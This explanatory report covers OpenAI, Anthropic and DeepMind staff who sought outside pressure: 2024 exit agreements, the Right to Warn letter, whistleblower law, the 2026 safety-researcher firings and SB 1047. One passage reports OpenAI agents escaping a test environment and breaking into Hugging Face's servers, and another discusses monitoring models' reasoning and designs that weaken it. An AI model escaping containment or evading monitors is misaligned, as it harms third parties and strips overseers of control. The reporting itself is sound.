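# Current and former AI lab employees who sought outside pressure on their labs

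## The 2024 resignations and OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are AI labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models, including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI says its mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and to ensure that it benefits everyone. Since 2024, some of the people who built these systems have asked the public, legislators, regulators and courts to constrain the companies they worked for. Many came from OpenAI, and their first big dispute with the company, in May 2024, was over whether former employees could criticise it.

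Outsiders see a lab's finished models and whatever the lab chooses to publish. Staff also see unreleased models, safety test results, and how managers divide researchers and computing power between products and safety work. A worried employee can argue with those managers, who still make the decision. An employee can also leak, passing confidential material to outsiders against the rules and usually in secret. In an appeal for outside pressure, the employee openly asks people the lab does not control to act, and may reveal no secrets. These approaches overlap in practice. For example, the exit agreements described below became public because former employees gave documents to a reporter.

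AI labs pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over months or years of work. Employees tend to think of vested equity as money already earned. But OpenAI is a private company, so holders cannot sell its equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, called that average the highest of any tech startup in history. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) described a former OpenAI researcher who held $700,000 of equity, thought it overvalued and could not sell.

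### Jan Leike's statement

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever spoke warmly of the company when he left. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then explained why on the social network X on 17 May.

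Fortune (2024) quoted the line that most newspapers used, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In the full text, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI*, Leike said the company should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, on security, monitoring and effects on society as well as on superalignment. He had disagreed with its leaders about this "for quite some time". He also said that for months his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for experiments.

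Leike wanted OpenAI to become "a safety-first AGI company". He closed the statement by urging OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture. His dissent was public and drew outside attention, but he sought change from within OpenAI and did not ask for a law, a regulator, an audit or any other outside oversight.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then signed a longer reply citing OpenAI's early calls for international governance of AGI, its safety work before the release of GPT-4, and its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing severe risks. They also accepted that meeting their safety bar might delay releases. They did not answer the complaint about computing power, the one complaint an outsider could hope to check.

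Press reports support the complaint that the team was short of computing power. A member of the team told TechCrunch at the time that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of what it had promised. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker finding that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The promise was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, so the company could argue that a slow first year did not break it. That defence is weaker because OpenAI dissolved the team within the first year.

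Not everyone thought the loss mattered. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Other commentators argued that departing staff who really believed their employer endangered humanity would surely have said more. On the day Leike's explanation appeared, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper published another reason why they had said so little.

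### How the exit agreement worked

Piper had seen the contract that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The process began, in effect, on their first day. New staff signed paperwork for "Profit Participation Units", OpenAI's form of equity, which for many were worth more than their salary. One line said that OpenAI would cancel the units, including vested ones, of anyone who left and did not sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a waiver in which the leaver agrees not to sue over things that have already happened. According to Piper's account, which thezvi reproduces, none of the staff Piper interviewed had given the line much thought.

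The release that OpenAI presented to departing employees was a long contract with many other terms. Its central term was a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality obligation, which covers only a company's non-public information, a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and public facts. In Piper's example, a former employee could break the clause by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor work.

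The contract also barred signatories from acknowledging that it existed, according to the passage of the Vox report that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted. A former employee who signed therefore could not criticise OpenAI or explain why, and outsiders easily took silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes another clause that made signatories liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke their promises, with no upper limit.

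In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's offer expired after seven days, although the original paperwork allowed 60. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's observation that this left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative said that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee refused the first version and took legal advice, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude the employee from future tender offers, while letting them keep their units. For someone holding equity in a private company, this has much the same effect as losing it, but it would have let OpenAI continue to say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

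Some people in the industry were unconcerned because non-disparagement terms are common in technology companies. Piper replied that a candidate who sees the clause in an offer letter can weigh it against the pay, whereas OpenAI presented it when employees left and offered in exchange only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". A court might well have refused to enforce the contract, but departing employees had a week to decide whether to risk several years' pay on that outcome.

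### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned in April 2024. He told Vox, in remarks that The Decoder reprinted, that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He had hoped that the company would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but concluded that it would not.

He explained the refusal in a forum thread that a user called simeon_c had started to ask whether donors should compensate him. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He guessed that the equity "would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When another user asked what the percentage meant, he explained that for every $85 he was giving up, the family had $15 left. TIME later put the equity at about $2 million.

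Kokotajlo kept his vested equity in the end. The Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* records that he confirmed this in May 2024. Accounts in which he "gave up" $2 million describe what he expected and was willing to lose when he refused to sign the exit agreement.

### From exposure to withdrawal

Piper's first report came out on Friday 17 May, and Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He also wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He said the company had been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month, and invited any worried former employee to contact him.

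The first of those claims was probably true, but it proved little, because a company has no reason to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in to it. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. That may be slightly too strong, since *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names a few other former employees who either did not sign or never received the agreement.

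On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. He had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023, which gave the company wide discretion to cancel vested units or exclude people from tender offers. Other executives, including the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed the letters and releases sent to departing employees. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know. They are strong evidence that he approved the power to cancel equity, but weaker evidence that he had read the clause or knew how staff were using it, since chief executives sign many documents. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked how his claim fitted with the documents.

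Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreement practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was at OpenAI at the time of the events, but he now works for a competitor.

By Thursday 23 May OpenAI had backed down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted a message to former employees promising that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it unless it was "mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kwon apologised for the distress.

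The general release came six days after the first report, and after the documents had become public. Altman had said a correction was already under way, which makes it harder to say how much the publicity achieved. But Vox had found the old terms in exit papers dated as late as 29 April, and the first apology offered only case-by-case relief. Press coverage and staff anger were enough to bring about the release without an order from a court or regulator.

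*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 people who might have signed but only five who had publicly reported their release, and raised concerns about former staff who now evaluated or regulated AI. Piper replied beneath the post that this gap was mostly an illusion. About half a dozen former employees who had been sources before the release had since confirmed theirs, and Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no message, except people with mutual clauses, such as Sutskever. Those who had left earlier could get a release by asking. One former employee gave a reason for the silence. OpenAI had lifted the promise not to criticise the company but not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so the former employee had to write back for permission to mention it.

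### The allegation about Anthropic

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar allegation against Anthropic. Citing private information, Habryka wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and never to mention the promise. Habryka did not accuse Anthropic of threatening vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied on the forum that the company had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity". However, it had included such terms in severance agreements by default, and had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. McCandlish regretted that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could disclose them. A former employee objected that their own agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden any mention of it. In a second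 reply, McCandlish did not dispute this and said that anyone who had signed was free to say so. Anthropic also released that former employee from the whole agreement.

Habryka was therefore right about the secrecy, but Anthropic put much less pressure on departing employees to sign. Someone who turned down its terms would lose a severance payment, typically some weeks' or months' pay not yet earned, while someone who refused OpenAI's risked losing years of earnings. Anthropic, like OpenAI, continued to honour mutual agreements.

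### What former staff still could not say

OpenAI withdrew the threat to cancel equity and released former employees from most of their lifelong promises not to criticise the company. It kept control of its tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change, but did not guarantee it. The release from the promises was also informal, and one former employee, by then at METR, an outside evaluator that tests labs' models, pointed out that only a document signed by both sides could change the original contract.

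Nobody had proposed to lift the larger restriction, the confidentiality obligations that employees take on when they join and that continue after they leave. Kokotajlo had refused to make any new promises when he left, but he wrote in the thread by simeon_c that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of these obligations. The METR employee thought that confidentiality suppressed more criticism than the non-disparagement clause had, because the most valuable criticism relies on what people saw inside a lab. The employee next listed a lab's informal power to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends.

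In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former lab staff asked for protection when raising concerns. He also told the press that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint behind this charge. Some employees believed that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that OpenAI's exit agreements might explain why the accusations had so few specifics. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a critic who gives no evidence is barred from sharing it or has none.

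In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. His figures imply about 14 departures, and two published lists together name 15. Goldman lists ten, and thezvi had listed five others in May, including Kokotajlo himself and two researchers whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks. The lists may not match Kokotajlo's definition of the group exactly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", and did not offer another number.

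Their reasons for leaving are less certain. Kokotajlo suspected that others shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, but he told Goldman that he could not speak for all of them. He described people "individually giving up", not an organised walkout. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AGI risk it could publish. However, some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. OpenAI had also formed a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. In September 2024 it added a "mission alignment" team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later broke up the team and moved its seven members elsewhere.

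Kokotajlo has since founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was lead author of "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of how AI might advance to superintelligence. A follow-up, "AI 2040: Plan A", describes how the world might get through that transition safely. Peter Sobat, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 70 percent. Readers can dispute the reasoning behind such a forecast without seeing any OpenAI documents, but the forecast doesn't show what was happening inside the company.

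## The Right to Warn letter and protection for staff who speak out

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The employees asked AI companies to loosen confidentiality obligations too.

The signatories argued that labs hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. Labs have only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which the signatories did not expect special governance arrangements inside a company to overcome. Until governments supervise labs effectively, employees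 are among the few people who can hold the labs accountable, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company they are worried about. Whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish staff for certain disclosures, were little help because they mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

On this argument, employees are a stopgap, and the case for letting them publish confidential material would be much weaker if regulators could inspect labs and require tests. Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, made the related point in TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* (2024) that nobody had yet required the companies to carry out safety tests, or limited what they could build if they skipped them.

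Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current lab employee who signed by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, computer scientists from outside the companies, endorsed the letter.

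### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to make voluntary commitments rather than asking legislators for a law. Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticizing it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested equity. OpenAI had largely conceded this in May.

Under the second principle, the company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The word "verifiably" matters because staff who use an ordinary company hotline have to trust the company to keep them anonymous. The third would let staff raise concerns openly with the same recipients and with the public, provided they protected trade secrets.

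The fourth principle was the most contentious because it covered confidential information. A company would promise not to retaliate against people who published such information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should reveal no more than necessary and should first try an adequate anonymous process if one existed. If none existed, staff would remain free to go straight to the public. A company could make public disclosure much less likely by building a good internal channel. But the signatories did not settle who would judge whether a channel was adequate, or whether a process had "failed" if the board heard a concern and disagreed with it.

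### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the field needed some whistleblower protection but called this proposal "obviously crazy". He thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", and that a lab's confidential information could be dangerous in itself. He also described an informal bargain in which lab leaders allowed, and even supported, their staff worrying about AI risk in public, on condition that nobody shared confidential information. He thought that if safety researchers reserved the right to break that condition, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

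Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues did invite her into launch discussions, knowing that her ethical concerns might delay a release. Her experience is some evidence that product teams will tolerate an objector. Achiam's main worry was about a colleague who might later publish what was said in the meeting, and her experience is weaker evidence that teams would tolerate that.

Saunders, who later testified to the Senate, and Ziegler both said the aim was to get companies to create a reporting procedure that staff would use. On that reading, the threat of public disclosure gives companies a reason to create one, and "carte blanche" is an exaggeration. But Achiam was right that the wording left a lot to an individual employee's judgement. He preferred to protect only discussion of risk that involved no confidential material. This would have kept secrets safer but excluded test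 results and internal memos, which are often the best evidence an employee has.

Platformer complained that the signatories had "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like and did not connect their general alarm to particular products or decisions. Nanda's reason for signing partly answers this. He had nothing to warn about at either of his employers, but believed any lab trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust. Hilton gave an example of how the channel might be used. He thought that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was well drafted, but that commercial pressure might leave teams too little time to carry it out, and that an employee who saw the company break it could report it only to the company.

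Employees can reasonably ask for protection when they speak out without first proving misconduct. Equally, the Right to Warn letter is poor evidence that any lab was behaving badly, and some readers read too much into it. Two months after it was published, a letter to Sam Altman released by Senator Warren's office (2024) quoted the signatories as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words are not in the open letter, which does not accuse any company by name, but Kokotajlo had said much the same about his own resignation.

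Kokotajlo's one specific accusation to the press, about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing, was better supported. According to Senator Warren's office, Microsoft later withdrew its denial and admitted that it had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

In response to the open letter, an OpenAI spokeswoman defended the company's safety record and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. TIME reported that Google DeepMind did not comment.

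### The securities complaint

In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers found a way around the problem that risky conduct is often legal. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about the company's contracts instead of its models. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to it. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had broken it in four ways:

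- Its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had already reformed its contracts, so that other AI companies would not impose a similar "code of silence". Their case had a firmer legal basis than the open letter's, because a contract can be unlawful even if the conduct it conceals is lawful. But success would mainly have helped people who wanted to report to the authorities, and would not have allowed anyone to tell the public about a weak safety test.

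Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to OpenAI on 22 July, and Jason Kwon replied for the company on 31 July. Kwon said the company had voided its non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. Its handbook prohibited retaliation and stated that staff could report to any government agency. Since March 2024 the company had also run an "Integrity Line" for staff to raise safety concerns anonymously. Four current employees signed the open letter about three months after that line opened, so presumably they did not think it was enough.

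Other members of Congress pressed for evidence that these measures worked. Grassley (2024), the Republican senator from Iowa, asked how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. In a letter, Senator Warren's office asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one. Her office also asked whether the handbook or an employment agreement would prevail if they conflicted. This was a good question because the whistleblowers had complained about the agreements, and a company can rewrite its handbook at any time.

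### What the law protects

Suppose a tester at a California lab has one week to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers had a month for earlier models, but no law sets how long the test must take. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o. Grassley cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team sped through its tests to meet the company's own launch date in May 2024.

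Ordinary whistleblower law would probably not protect the tester. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal protections for private-sector workers are generally tied to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. The tester has no violation to report. If they took the test plan to a government agency or a newspaper, the lab could treat this as a breach of confidentiality.

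If the lab had adopted the Right to Warn principles, the tester could report anonymously to the board, a regulator or an independent expert body. If that failed, or if the lab had no such process, the tester could publish whatever confidential details were needed to explain the risk, and the lab would have promised not to retaliate. This protection would be weak because it would rest only on the lab's promise, and the lab and the tester could easily disagree about whether the earlier report had failed.

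SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for leading AI developers, gives enforceable rights to a smaller group of people. Its AI-specific whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester would qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the same rushed test probably would not. The tester would also need reasonable cause to believe either that the lab had broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

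A rushed test does not by itself show a danger on that scale, although a test for biological weapons risk is more likely than most to find one. The tester's better argument might be that the lab had departed from its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the largest developers to write and follow. If so, the rushed test would be unlawful. Even then, the provisions would protect the tester only for taking the concern to managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities, and not to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

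Critics consider these protections too narrow. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The catastrophe threshold makes early warnings particularly difficult. Someone who sees a test cut short often cannot tell how serious an undetected problem is, because the test that would have measured it was not completed.

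The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would protect private-sector AI staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Federal law has long used that standard for government employees, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. A tester who reasonably believed that the shortened test had left such a danger unexamined would have a much better claim under this bill than under SB 53.

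In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress regards the defence bill as one it must pass. Neither version had become law when they wrote in late August 2026. Both would protect people who report concerns inside the company or to the government, and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

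### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024. That June, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its models and research secrets well enough against espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. By his account, he sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. He said the company later told him that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned.

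OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. He says that OpenAI objected to one line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, and that sharing such documents was normal at the company. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation because he could not remember who had received the document. The company has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

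Whether the Right to Warn principles would have protected Aschenbrenner depends on why OpenAI dismissed him. He says it was for taking a security concern to the board, which is clearly the kind of dismissal the principles were meant to prevent. OpenAI says it was for mishandling information, and a company can still dismiss people for that after promising not to punish warnings. Someone independent would have to determine the real reason.

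The reason for a later firing is also disputed. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. At the start of October it emerged that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train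 or use).

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe any of the violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

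Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

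Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. People can now often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but some new designs could make this harder. Balesni says board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

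In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni insist that they were doing their jobs, and do not present themselves as campaigners or whistleblowers. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their work required, and they deny being the source of a news report about designs that are harder to monitor. They addressed the letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies and also published it.

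Korbak's account and OpenAI's denial could both be true. A company might have no objection to a researcher's safety concerns and still fire that researcher for sending the wrong file to an outside evaluator. Much depends on what the rules were at the time. OpenAI says they were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say it was still writing policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Publishing the policy and the alleged breaches would help settle this.

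The existing proposals protect people who raise an alarm, so they fit this case badly. SB 53's provisions do not cover conversations with METR. The Right to Warn principles come closer, since they name independent expert organisations as proper recipients, but they apply to "risk-related concerns", not to the ordinary exchange of information in a joint investigation. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked the company to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns openly, avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

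### OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI kept METR, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI and METR have agreed only in outline on a further test, of the systems that monitor models.

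The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides which of Transluce's requests to grant, can ask for redactions of non-public information, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months and a similar right to explain publicly what limited their work.

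Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thought they fell well short of the September pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

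NPR reported that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive discussion with someone who approaches them without the company's advance approval. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to describe a rushed test without the company finding out would need a different channel.

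## Appeals to lawmakers, from SB 1047 to the 2026 warnings

The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for voluntary promises. Within three months, two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, were urging California to pass SB 1047, which their former employer opposed.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that included tests. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable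 risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state attorney general could have sued.

The bill would also have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labour commissioner that a model posed such a risk, even if the developer had broken no rule. The Markup (2024) reported that legislators expanded these protections on a committee's recommendation in June, shortly after the Right to Warn letter. The timing suggests that the employees influenced the text, but doesn't prove it.

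### OpenAI's objections and the former employees' reply

On 21 August OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI supported the aim of safe development, but Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. He said that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thinly. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, weaken the United States against China and drive engineers out of California. In his view, states could still legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

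Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain.

Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders. They took Kwon's arguments in turn:

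- **Federal efforts were already under way.** They answered that none of these would protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
- **Congress should act instead.** Its leaders had said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. If they changed their minds, a federal law could override California's.
- **The bill would slow innovation.** AI developers, including OpenAI, had already accepted most of its requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would make them show the public that they were keeping their word.
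- **Developers would leave California.** They said OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act, and the exodus never happened. Moving would not help anyway, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state.

The third reply has independent support. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in its analysis of the bill that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". But the two former employees never answered Kwon's point about expertise. To judge whether a lab had tested properly for biological weapons risk, the attorney general's office would have needed specialists that few state governments employ.

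They also accused Altman of calling for regulation only until "actual regulation is on the table". They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance, though they disliked some of those amendments. OpenAI said it strongly disagreed with their account of its position.

### The employees' statement and the veto

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, a much larger group of current and former lab employees backed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113. The employees wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate"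 for companies to test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

The claim was modest and disclosed nothing confidential. It was valuable because some of the signatories would have had to help run the tests that the bill's opponents called a burden.

Thirty-seven signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to figures Tech.co took from the San Francisco Standard. The rest included former employees, people who signed anonymously, and staff whose employers were friendlier to the bill. Jan Leike signed, as did Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, who risked much less by signing than a researcher at OpenAI did.

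Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, giving three main reasons (Newsom 2024). He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so it would have applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". He also said regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

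The first reason supports covering more models, and hardly supports covering none. The second is a more serious disagreement. Wiener's bill would have regulated developers because a general-purpose model can end up in any setting, and testing it before release is the last chance to catch dangers common to all of them. Newsom wanted the rules to depend more on where a model was used, which would spare harmless uses but leave nobody clearly responsible for the model itself.

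Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Fortune reported that he turned to a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and startup founder who had publicly opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the next year's law to that working group, which it traces to the veto. The law kept the published safety frameworks and a narrower form of whistleblower protection, but dropped the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

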